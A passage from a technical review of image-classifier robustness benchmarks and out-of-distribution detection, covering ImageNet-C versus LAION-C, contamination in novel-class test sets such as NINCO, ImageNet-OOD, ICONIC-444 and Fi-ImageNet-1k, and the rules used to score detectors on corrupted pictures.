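Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, which prepares a network for ImageNet-C's noise types but little else. AugMix uses more varied augmentations and keeps more than half of its gain on other corruptions.

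Five other networks, whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation, had errors between 3.4 points lower and 1.1 points higher on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, so ImageNet-C-bar is not simply the harder benchmark.

Results on the new set also depend on which corruptions it contains. Leaving out two of the ten types (the checkerboard and one kind of noise) would bring AutoAugment to 57.3% and Patch Gaussian to 57.2%, against 57.4% for plain training, so their remaining advantage would disappear. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix cut the error on one regular wave pattern by 31 points but the error on inverse sparkles by only 2.3 points. The average over these ten types is therefore only a rough estimate of how a method will do on another type.

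ImageNet-C includes four extra corruption types for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues point out that these resemble the test types, as speckle noise resembles Gaussian noise, so a method that overfits to one group will also look good on the other. They propose tuning on some corruptions and reserving visibly different ones for the final test. To explain why Taori's and Hendrycks's groups disagree about natural shifts, they suggest that gains may carry over to real photographs only where the real damage resembles the simulated kind.

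### Blur and noise in web pictures

Web-scale training sets contain whatever people upload. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a version of LAION with about 400 million pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and pixelated pictures. They conclude that most of ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for networks trained on such data, and that high scores may reflect exposure instead of an ability to generalise. (Test sets of novel classes have a similar problem, since pretraining may include the supposedly unknown objects.)

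Researchers still use the benchmark this way. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports ImageNet-C results for a large CLIP network trained on web data, and *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog as out-of-distribution tests.

Exposure to web pictures is not enough for a good score, however. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares networks by their average failure rate on ImageNet-C:

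| Network | Training pictures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 39.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 38.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 37.5% |
| ViT-B/32, larger input | ImageNet-21K and ImageNet | 26.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 21.7% |
| CLIP, EVA02-L/14 | Two billion web pictures | 15.4% |

(These rates are too low to be ordinary error rates, so they probably count only pictures that the network classifies correctly before the corruption.) The small CLIP networks were trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures but did hardly better than a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. A similar network trained on curated pictures did much better, and the best results came from larger networks. The comparison is loose, because the networks differ in design, input size and training method as well as data, but it is evidence against attributing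 every good ImageNet-C score from a web-trained network to exposure to the corruptions in training.

Some corruptions also remain hard for these networks. Zaigrajew and colleagues looked for ImageNet-C corruptions that reliably lowered accuracy across several networks and found only Gaussian and shot noise, at severity 4. They checked only a few kinds of object. Heavy sensor noise may be rarer online than blur or compression, but it was also among the harder corruptions for older networks, so its difficulty doesn't prove that it is absent from the web.

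### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C around distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

| Distortion | What happens to the picture |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of matching average colour replace its tiles |
| Vertical Lines | Short coloured line segments replace the original detail |
| Glitched | Blocks slide sideways and the colour channels separate |
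| Luminance Checkerboard | Neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker |
| Geometric Shapes | Hundreds of circles, squares and stars cover it |
| Stickers | Patches cut from other photographs cover it |

Each distortion has five levels. Applying them all to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, 273 for each of 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and tool, gives 131,040 test pictures. Using only 16 classes made it practical to test people, who can't keep 1,000 labels in mind. Random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy.

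They tested 58 vision networks, and on a smaller sample also GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google that accept pictures. Nineteen students provided the human comparison. In a darkened cabin, each saw 600 pictures for 2.5 seconds apiece and had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, for a total of 11,400 answers. These are accuracies in percent, averaged over the five levels:

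| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 28.0 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 20.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 23.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |

The best network, the very large EVA-G, averaged 67.5% over all six distortions. GPT-4o reached 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and the average person 47.0%. Li and colleagues see this as a "paradigm shift" because people had easily beaten networks in such tests a few years earlier.

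The averages obscure differences between distortions. People and the best networks were about level on the three distortions that break up shapes and textures, and people beat every network at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. The networks' large leads came from the other three. Stickers and Geometric Shapes hide more than 60% of the object at the mildest level and more than 90% at the strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks rely on the bits of background still visible, such as a strip of water that suggests a boat. The leading networks had also trained on ImageNet photographs, where they could learn which backgrounds go with which objects, while the students had only a short practice session.

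Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" for each distortion is the best of about six people. A larger group would probably have produced higher top scores.

Networks and people also tended to fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If a person is right on half of the pictures and a network on 80%, chance alone would make them agree on 50%. An observed agreement of 60% would give κ = 0.2. The measured values reached only about 0.45, where 1 would mean identical mistakes.

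The most recent models scored here date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. The human figures remain useful, but the comparison with the "best network" applies only to that earlier generation. *Back to Source* (2026) uses the distortions for a different purpose, applying them to pictures of novel classes to test methods that adapt a network while it is running.

### Whether LAION-C is new to the networks

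Low accuracy could mean that a distortion has destroyed the information in the picture. To rule this out, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large web-trained network on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. Accuracy in percent changed as follows:

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
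| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Most of the pictures are therefore solvable, although the hardest ones may not be. A separate breakdown by level gives only 14.3% after fine-tuning on the strongest Stickers level. (The breakdown doesn't fully agree with the averages above. Its figures for Stickers average 45.4% before and 61.0% after, and those for Geometric Shapes 12.3% and 90.2%. Both versions show a clear gain.)

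The gains are also some evidence that the mosaics were new to the network, since a network that had already learned to classify images despite them would have had less to gain. But a network with some experience of mosaics might also improve after training on hundreds of thousands of examples made with the test's own code. A matching experiment on ImageNet-C would show whether training on its corruptions produces smaller gains.

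Li and colleagues base their claim of novelty partly on difficulty. On versions of both benchmarks with the same 16 classes, networks plateaued on ImageNet-C, while their scores on LAION-C stayed low and widely spread. They reason that the harder test is probably further from the training data. However, they had made LAION-C hard by design, tuning the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a mid-sized network did no better than chance. A familiar corruption becomes just as hard if it is strong enough. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their two benchmarks before comparing them.

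They also used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how much two collections of pictures differ. It summarises each collection by the average μ of a network's internal values and by their covariance Σ, which records how they vary together:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The FID was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. LAION-C is therefore further from a typical web picture, but the web may still contain pictures like those in LAION-C. If 1% of LAION-400M were blurred, a network would have four million blurred pictures to learn from, yet they would move the dataset's average only a hundredth of the way towards blur. Mintun and colleagues found that distances between averages predicted corruption error poorly, because a few similar training examples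 can be enough to reduce the error.

FID is also not fully independent of difficulty. Li and colleagues computed it with a CLIP-trained network similar to many of the networks they tested. Strong distortion of any kind is likely to push such a network's internal values away from normal, which would both worsen its answers and increase FID.

Some of the six distortions may not be rare either. Photographic mosaics are familiar as posters, and the code for Glitched was inspired by a public program for making glitched images. Vertical Lines has no obvious counterpart.

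ImageNet-C and LAION-C still rank networks similarly. Among 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so roughly five in six pairs of networks came out in the same order on both benchmarks. LAION-C is good at separating strong networks that score close together on ImageNet-C, but there is weaker evidence that it measures generalisation to unseen corruptions.

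### Removing test-like pictures from training

Removing the suspect pictures and training again is a more direct way to test whether exposure explains a score. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this for sketches and other renditions in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's pictures in LAION-400M and of 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with a duplicate in its training data and 35% of those with no close match.

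For each test image, researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every image from a reduced version of LAION that was more similar to the test image than that one. The remaining web data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. For ImageNet-Sketch, this filtering removed 8.3 million of 201 million images, and the accuracy of a newly trained CLIP model fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would classify only about 14% of the sketches correctly. For ImageNet-R, the filtering reduced CLIP's accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

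Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But for a test sketch of a dog, the purge removed similar sketches of dogs and left sketches of cats. The follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 6.4% of the pictures left after the purge were renditions, around 11 million. In that study, a CLIP model trained on 57 million pictures, all photographs, got 17.8% right on cleaned-up rendition tests, while one trained on a random LAION sample of the same size got 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the score to 40.8% and hardly changed accuracy on photographs.

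A network could likewise learn to handle blur from pictures of cats and apply what it learned to blurred dogs. To test this, researchers would have to remove nearly all blurred pictures, whatever they show, from a web-scale training set and train again. Choosing what to remove would be harder for blur than for sketches, because many ordinary photographs are slightly out of focus. Li and colleagues cite both studies to support their argument, but the studies concern style and do not measure how much exposure to corruptions in training contributes to ImageNet-C scores.

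### Novelty against realism

Li and colleagues accept that a corruption may have to be highly artificial to be new to a web-trained network. People will have uploaded examples of any damage that is common in real photographs, so most users will rarely meet a corruption that is absent from billions of uploaded pictures. Greater certainty that a corruption is new therefore usually means there is less reason to care about it for its own sake.

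A traffic-sign classifier benefits from training on foggy images. Even if it has seen many of them, a test with realistic fog helps its developers estimate how often it will misread a sign in fog. The result can't show how the classifier would cope with a condition that nobody had thought of.

LAION-C is meant for that second purpose, as a stand-in for unforeseen conditions. This works only if networks that handle distortions such as vertical lines and stickers well also handle other unforeseen distortions well. That may not hold, because the gains from some training methods nearly disappeared on the different corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar. Good scores on LAION-C's six distortions are better evidence than good scores on one, but they don't establish how well a network would handle others.

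The conflict is weaker for pictures that cameras produce but people don't upload. People delete failed photographs, and a car's camera with a cracked lens or a loose connection may produce frames that resemble few pictures on the web. Developers can collect such frames from their own equipment, but they would still need to check what the pretraining data contained. Researchers can also make an ordinary corruption new to a network by training it only on pictures screened to exclude that corruption, but they would then be testing a different network from the one in use.

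Mintun and colleagues mention glare as a corruption that might matter for driving and that a seemingly robust network might fail on. A car maker could follow their advice by tuning on fog and rain and keeping glare for the final test. That would be a fair test of an unfamiliar condition for a network trained only on the maker's own screened pictures, but it might not be for one trained on web images, which include many photographs taken against the sun.

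## How test sets of novel classes are built

The images in a test set of novel classes must not show anything from a class the classifier was trained on. This is hard to ensure for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include common things such as hay, plates and poles.

### Held-out classes and borrowed datasets

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a software package of the same name with standard tests for monitors. The package supports two ways of getting images of novel classes.

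One way to build a test set of novel classes is to hold out some classes of a single dataset. In CIFAR-6/4, researchers train a classifier on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes and use the other four as novel classes. All the images come from the same collection, so a monitor has to detect the novel classes mostly from the objects themselves. But researchers have to train a classifier specifically for the test, and telling six classes from four is a much smaller problem than most real ones.

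The other method is to treat a whole dataset as known and take the novel images from elsewhere. For example, researchers show photographs of house numbers to a CIFAR-10 classifier. This lets them test any finished classifier, including the many that others have trained on ImageNet. The drawback is that the novel images usually differ from the known ones in more than their classes.

### Near and far sets

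OpenOOD divides the borrowed sets into near and far. In the 2022 version, near sets were meant to differ from the known pictures only in their classes, while far sets also looked obviously different. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, use these pairings:

| Known classes | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
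| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the older Tiny Images collection and show similar kinds of objects. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection whose roughly 21,000 classes include the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet benchmark.

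For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into near and far groups by what the pictures show. ImageNet's classes are too diverse for that, so they sorted its test sets by how well monitors had done on them. As a result, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O moved from near in 2022 to far in 2023, although their pictures were the same.

On ImageNet, near sets are harder partly by definition. The softmax monitor on a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 76.0% on the near sets and 85.2% on the far ones. On CIFAR-100, where the sets are grouped by content, AUROC was higher on the near sets (80.3%) than on the far ones (77.8%). A classifier can be confident even on images that look very different to a person from the ones it was trained on.

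### Known objects in "novel" pictures

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random pictures from each of the sets that researchers commonly borrow for ImageNet. They counted the pictures that contained an object from one of the 1,000 known classes and ignored unclear cases:

| Test set | Pictures with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
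| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

(With 400 pictures, the rates near 50% are accurate to about 5 points either way.)

Some of this contamination comes from the choice of classes. Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has "hay". The largest group in Species is fungi, and ImageNet has "mushroom". Other contamination is accidental, as when a picture of the sky includes an aeroplane, a table knife lies next to a plate, or an image of a "striped" texture shows a zebra. Comparing lists of class names can catch overlapping classes but not accidental contamination.

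Contamination distorts scores because the test counts a correct acceptance as an error. One picture from Places shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognises the pole with confidence above the 38% threshold, so the softmax monitor accepts the answer. The test records a miss because the picture is supposed to be novel. The weaker ResNet-50 doesn't recognise anything, so its confidence stays low and the monitor raises an alarm, which the test counts as a success.

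The size of the effect is easy to work out. In what follows, the miss rate is FPR95 in the sense used for ODIN, the share of supposedly novel pictures that a monitor accepts when 95% of ordinary ones pass. Let *p* be the share of test pictures with a known object, *m* the share of truly novel pictures that the monitor accepts, and *a* the share of pictures with a known object that it accepts. Then

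$$\text{measured miss rate} = (1-p)\,m + p\,a$$

A worse monitor can get a better score if some of the supposedly novel test pictures contain known objects. In Species, the share of such pictures, *p*, is 57%. With that share, an invented monitor that accepts 20% of the novel pictures and 80% of those with known objects has a measured miss rate of 54%. A second invented monitor accepts 30% of the novel pictures and 50% of those with known objects, which is worse on both counts, but its measured miss rate is 41%. About 84% of the first monitor's supposed errors are correct acceptances. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a share above 85% for a strong monitor on the real Species set.

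Removing the contaminated pictures from Species lowered the softmax monitor's miss rate by 25.6 points. It lowered the miss rate of the Mahalanobis monitor, which measures how far a picture's activations lie from those of the known classes, by 33.2 points. Contamination had therefore made the Mahalanobis monitor's lead look smaller than it was.

Their rule excludes a picture from the test if a known object appears anywhere in it, even in the background. The rule is debatable as a definition, but it is a sensible way to build a test set because it leaves out pictures whose correct answer is open to dispute. For example, if a classifier answers "orange" for a photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it, the rule treats the answer as correct, but a user who wanted to identify the animal would not.

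### A set checked picture by picture

Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the rule in NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", which has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They chose varied, difficult classes and inspected every picture themselves. Next to each picture, they displayed the five known classes that a network rated most likely, as a reminder. They removed any picture that showed, or might have shown, an object from a known class. They also removed pictures that didn't show the novel object, such as photographs of animal tracks.

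The test set excludes classes that an existing ImageNet label could fairly describe. For example, it leaves out the Sumatran orangutan because "orangutan" is a fair answer, even though the species is arguably novel, since ImageNet's "orangutan" class lists the scientific name of the Bornean species.

Even without contamination to penalise them, most of the eleven monitoring methods tested on a large range of networks did not consistently beat the softmax baseline, the simplest method. Only a variant of the Mahalanobis monitor and some methods based on the angle between activations beat it fairly reliably.

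The average hides large differences between classes. The best combination of network and monitor missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often took for sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it took for bagels. A different choice of 64 classes could have given a very different average, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing results for each class.

The NINCO paper also supplies 17 sets of artificial images, such as plain black or white ones, which a failing camera might produce. Two monitors that did well on NINCO with some networks accepted every black, white and grey image when run on a ConvNeXt network, a failure that natural photographs alone would not have exposed.

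NINCO addresses contamination but not differences between sources. It takes 35 of its 64 classes from Species, a dataset of pictures that people uploaded to iNaturalist, while ImageNet's pictures come from elsewhere on the web.

### Monitors that react to the source

A monitor can score well on images taken from another dataset by reacting to how they were collected or processed. Zhang and colleagues left two once-popular sets out of OpenOOD v1.5 because obvious artefacts in the images made detection trivial. Less visible differences could have the same effect.

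Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set to reduce such differences. They took their pictures from ImageNet-21k, whose makers had used the same collection process as for the 1,000 known classes, and narrowed it down as follows:

1. They removed the known classes, together with all broader and narrower ones. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream.
2. They removed all living things. WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts behind ImageNet's labels, sorts them inconsistently, and does not list cattle under herbivores.
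3. They removed classes too close to the distinctions a classifier might really have learned. A network trained to tell dogs from vehicles may have learned "animal", and then a cat is not clearly novel.
4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by sight, which ruled out violas because of violins, and another six hours removing mislabelled pictures.

This left 31,807 pictures in 637 classes, from fried eggs to capacitors.

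In their first experiment, they compared these pictures with ImageNet-R's cartoons and paintings of known classes. They divided each set into 100 groups by distance to the nearest ImageNet picture, as measured by a separate network. At equal distances, three newer monitors (Energy, ViM and ReAct) separated the cartoons and paintings from ordinary ImageNet pictures better than they separated the novel objects, so they were more sensitive to a change of style than to a new class.

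A photograph of an ostrich shows the same tendency. The softmax monitor and the three newer monitors, Energy, ViM and ReAct, all rated the original as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. After Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in, the classifier still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, and the softmax monitor still rated it as more familiar than 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. The figure fell to 83.7% for Energy and to about 61% for ViM and ReAct.

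Monitors were also tested on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so a monitor that reads its values should do no better than chance at telling known classes from novel ones. On ImageNet-OOD the monitors were near chance, but they rated strongly blurred pictures from ImageNet-C as less familiar than clean ones, and noisy pictures as more familiar. Monitors therefore respond partly to properties of the pixels that affect even an untrained network's values.

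Finally, they measured the AUROC of nine monitors with ordinary ImageNet pictures as the known set, averaged over 13 trained networks. These are some of the results in percent:

| Monitor | Novel pictures from OpenImage-O | Novel pictures from ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 |

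Max-Logit, which uses the largest raw score without applying softmax, beat the softmax monitor by 3.3 points on OpenImage-O but by only 0.7 on ImageNet-OOD. ViM and ASH-B also led on OpenImage-O but not on ImageNet-OOD, where no monitor beat the softmax monitor by as much as one point.

OpenImage-O comes from a different collection, so source cues are a plausible reason for the larger gains there. The table alone can't prove this, because the two sets also contain different objects, and newer monitors may be better at the easier objects. The experiments with matched distances, the ostrich and untrained networks make source cues a more convincing explanation.

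ImageNet-OOD contains no living things, so it can't test whether a monitor distinguishes a novel species, such as a fur seal, from a similar known one, such as a sea lion. Several of NINCO's hardest classes are of this kind.

### Novel classes in the pretraining data

Another problem with taking novel pictures from ImageNet-21k is that developers often pretrain a network on the whole dataset before fine-tuning it on the 1,000 classes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out in *ICONIC-444* that such a network may already have been trained on similar pictures, which could inflate a monitor's score. If "capacitor" was one of its pretraining labels, its activations may still distinguish capacitors from other classes. The 13 networks in the ImageNet-OOD experiments were trained only on the 1,000 classes, so this problem does not affect those results.

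Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar pictures, a method called outlier exposure, can help it detect novel classes. In OpenOOD v1.5, this raised the AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3% on CIFAR-100's near sets and from 77.8% to 81.4% on its far sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gain on the near sets to the similarity between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of those sets. They had made sure that no class appeared in both. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes overlapped, which turned the test into ordinary classification.

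Ordinary pretraining does not train a network to give low confidence on any inputs, and the evidence that it inflates scores is weaker. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k clearly improved detection on NINCO, but the improvement did not differ substantially between NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k and those that don't. If exposure to the novel classes were the reason for the improvement, it should have been larger for the overlapping classes.

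ImageNet-21k has a "fur seal" class, and a vision transformer trained to predict ImageNet-21k labels recognised 92% of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. Yet the monitor missed 98% of them, even though it ran on a transformer pretrained on the same collection. Including a class in pretraining therefore does not guarantee that a monitor will flag it later. Pretraining may help mainly by giving the network better general features.

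Researchers can't make this comparison properly for networks trained on billions of web pictures, because there is no list of the classes in the training data.

### Pictures from a sorting machine

Krumpl and colleagues took 3.1 million new pictures for ICONIC-444, which they released in January 2026. They dropped small objects, such as nuts, grains, pasta and glass shards, through an industrial sorting machine, where a camera photographed each one in free fall against a blue background. Food makes up 387 of the 444 classes.

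The design prevents almost all contamination. Each picture shows one object, and each object was photographed only once. The researchers bought pure materials, ran one class at a time through the machine, cleaned it between runs, and checked suspicious pictures by hand.

One food benchmark has four classification tasks, which cover 7 classes of almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 kinds of undamaged food. For each task, the near set contains other food classes and the far set contains non-food objects. An "extreme" set contains photographs from ImageNet and three other public datasets, and a synthetic set simulates faults such as camera failures.

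They tested 22 monitors on two small network designs, which classified 93% to 96% of the known objects correctly. These are miss rates in percent, averaged over networks and tasks:

| Monitor | Near | Far | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7 | 19.8 | 0.0 |
| ViM | 45.4 | 32.4 | 15.9 |
| Softmax | 68.8 | 60.7 | 57.2 |

On average, the softmax monitor accepted more than half of the photographs from public datasets as food. GRAM, which measures how activations within the hidden layers vary together, was the best monitor, but in the almond task it missed 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

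Throwing away 5% of good food is too wasteful for a factory, so Krumpl and colleagues also set the threshold to let 99% of known objects through. GRAM's miss rate on the near sets then rose to 54.6%. Such a strict threshold needs many pictures because it depends on the most unusual 1% of the known test pictures. That would be only ten pictures in a set of 1,000, but it is 237 in the wheat task, which has about 23,700.

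GRAM beat the softmax monitor on ICONIC-444's near sets, with an AUROC of 88.1% against 79.9%. On ImageNet's near sets in OpenOOD v1.5, it did worse than softmax, with 61.7% against 76.0%. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that uniform pictures of single objects, like those in ICONIC-444, produce more orderly activations, which helps monitors that read activations.

ICONIC-444 greatly reduces source cues in the near and far sets because the same camera photographed the known and novel objects. Small cues may remain, since it photographed each class in a separate run. The extreme set does not reduce source cues, and GRAM's perfect score there may reflect only the missing blue background. The dataset also makes it practical to train a classifier without pretraining, which rules out prior exposure to the novel classes. Its pictures have no scenery, clutter or changing light, so it is a good test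 of classifiers for sorting machines, but its value for testing a car's classifier is doubtful.

### Novel objects in ImageNet's own test set

The known set can be contaminated too, with pictures that show novel objects. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet and called the result ReImageNet. Seven annotators trained for the task worked through groups of related classes with the help of predictions from several networks. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the pictures showed more than one known class, and 3.8% showed no known class. An earlier relabelling of 625 classes, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), had put the last figure at about 5%.

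In September 2026, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, turned these mistakes into a test set. They began with the 2,597 pictures that ReImageNet's annotators had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. The annotators had marked 474 of them as "no ImageNet-1k class" and the other 2,123 as "uncertain". (Together these make up 5.2% of the validation set, more than the 3.8% above. ReImageNet's annotators are still revising their work, so the two figures may come from different stages.)

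For each picture, two new annotators had a description by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the known classes that looked most similar to a network, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label. They judged independently, and a third annotator joined them to discuss disagreements. They accepted a picture as novel only if they could name what it showed and no known object was visible:

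| Verdict | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Novel | 655 |
| Contains a known class | 962 |
| Ambiguous | 980 |

Of the 474 pictures that trained annotators had declared free of known classes, 197 contained one. This suggests that a single careful inspection is not enough, and that NINCO and ImageNet-OOD may also include some pictures of known classes.

The 655 novel pictures cover 522 things. One picture shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels "electric ray". A monitor is right to reject it, but the usual benchmarks count the rejection as a false alarm. The effect on existing scores is modest. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the validation pictures, a monitor rejects 2,500. For one of the best monitors, these include about 230 of the 655 novel pictures, so roughly 9% of its supposed false alarms would be correct.

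Fi-ImageNet-1k, with 655 pictures, is a very difficult test set. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 monitors on EVA02-L, the most accurate ImageNet classifier in their study. The lowest miss rate among the monitors was 16.9% on NINCO, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Because Fi-ImageNet-1k is so small, the last figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, but this is small compared with the gap between it and the other two.

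Networks that match pictures with text did somewhat better when the monitor also had names for things outside the known classes. The best network missed about 51% of the novel objects when a language model suggested the names, choosing close relatives of each known class, and only 6% when the monitor had the 522 correct names. The network could therefore distinguish most of the novel objects, but a monitor in use wouldn't know which names to include.

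Fi-ImageNet-1k largely removes source cues, since its pictures went through the same collection and checking as those of the known classes. The repeated review also makes contamination unlikely. The dataset doesn't address prior exposure, because most of the networks tested had been trained on ImageNet-21k or huge collections of web pictures.

The 65% also doesn't estimate how often monitors miss novel objects in general, because the set, like ImageNet-A, contains only images that had already been misclassified. The people who checked ImageNet's labels got every one of them wrong, and more than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as another breed or a related species.

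Mislabelled training pictures may also contribute to the high miss rate. The ReImageNet team relabelled only validation pictures, and ImageNet's training pictures probably contain similar mistakes. If some training pictures labelled "electric ray" show barbs, the classifier has learned from those wrong labels to confidently call a barb an electric ray. Researchers could test this by correcting the training labels for a few such classes, retraining the classifier, and checking whether the monitor then rejects the barb.

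## What counts as a correct alarm

A monitor should reject the Denison barb, but researchers disagree about a foggy speed-limit sign. They score monitors on such pictures by three different rules: always reject a corrupted picture, never reject it, or reject it only if the classifier's answer is wrong. These are the correct decisions under each rule:

| Picture | Always reject | Never reject | Errors only |
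|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, right answer | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary, wrong answer | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Corrupted, right answer | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Corrupted, wrong answer | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Novel class | Reject | Reject | Reject |

### One monitor under three rules

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier labels 1,000 brightened images and gets 552 right, matching the accuracy Guérin and colleagues report at a brightness factor of 3. A hypothetical monitor rejects 350 of the 448 wrong answers and 150 of the 552 right ones, 500 in total.

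| Rule | Pictures to reject | Share of them detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reject | 1,000 | 50% | Not defined |
| Never reject | 0 | Not defined | 50% |
| Errors only | 448 | 78% | 27% |

The monitor is useful because 402 of the 500 answers it accepts are right, which raises accuracy from 55% to 80%. But a coin toss would also reject about half of the brightened pictures, so it would score the same as this monitor under both the always-reject and never-reject rules. Only the errors-only rule distinguishes the two, since a coin toss would catch 50% of the errors with 50% false alarms.

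A monitor that rejected exactly the 448 wrong answers would score even worse under the always-reject rule, because it would detect 45% of the brightened pictures, fewer than the coin would.

### The case for always rejecting

Accuracy on clear pictures is little evidence of accuracy in fog, so developers have no good reason to expect a right answer in fog, even when the classifier gives one. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly argues that monitors should detect covariate shifts because they can make a network's answers unreliable. Guérin and colleagues list several earlier experiments that used the same rule, in which researchers added noise, simulated rain or changed the brightness, and counted every altered picture as one to reject.

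The always-reject rule is also common in medical work. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts, and counted every photograph with either as OOD. The medical records don't mention the ink, so a monitor can detect it only by examining the image. One monitor, based on the Mahalanobis distance, had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions in colour, than for black ink. Under the always-reject rule, missing a black ink mark counts as an error by the monitor even if the diagnosis is right.

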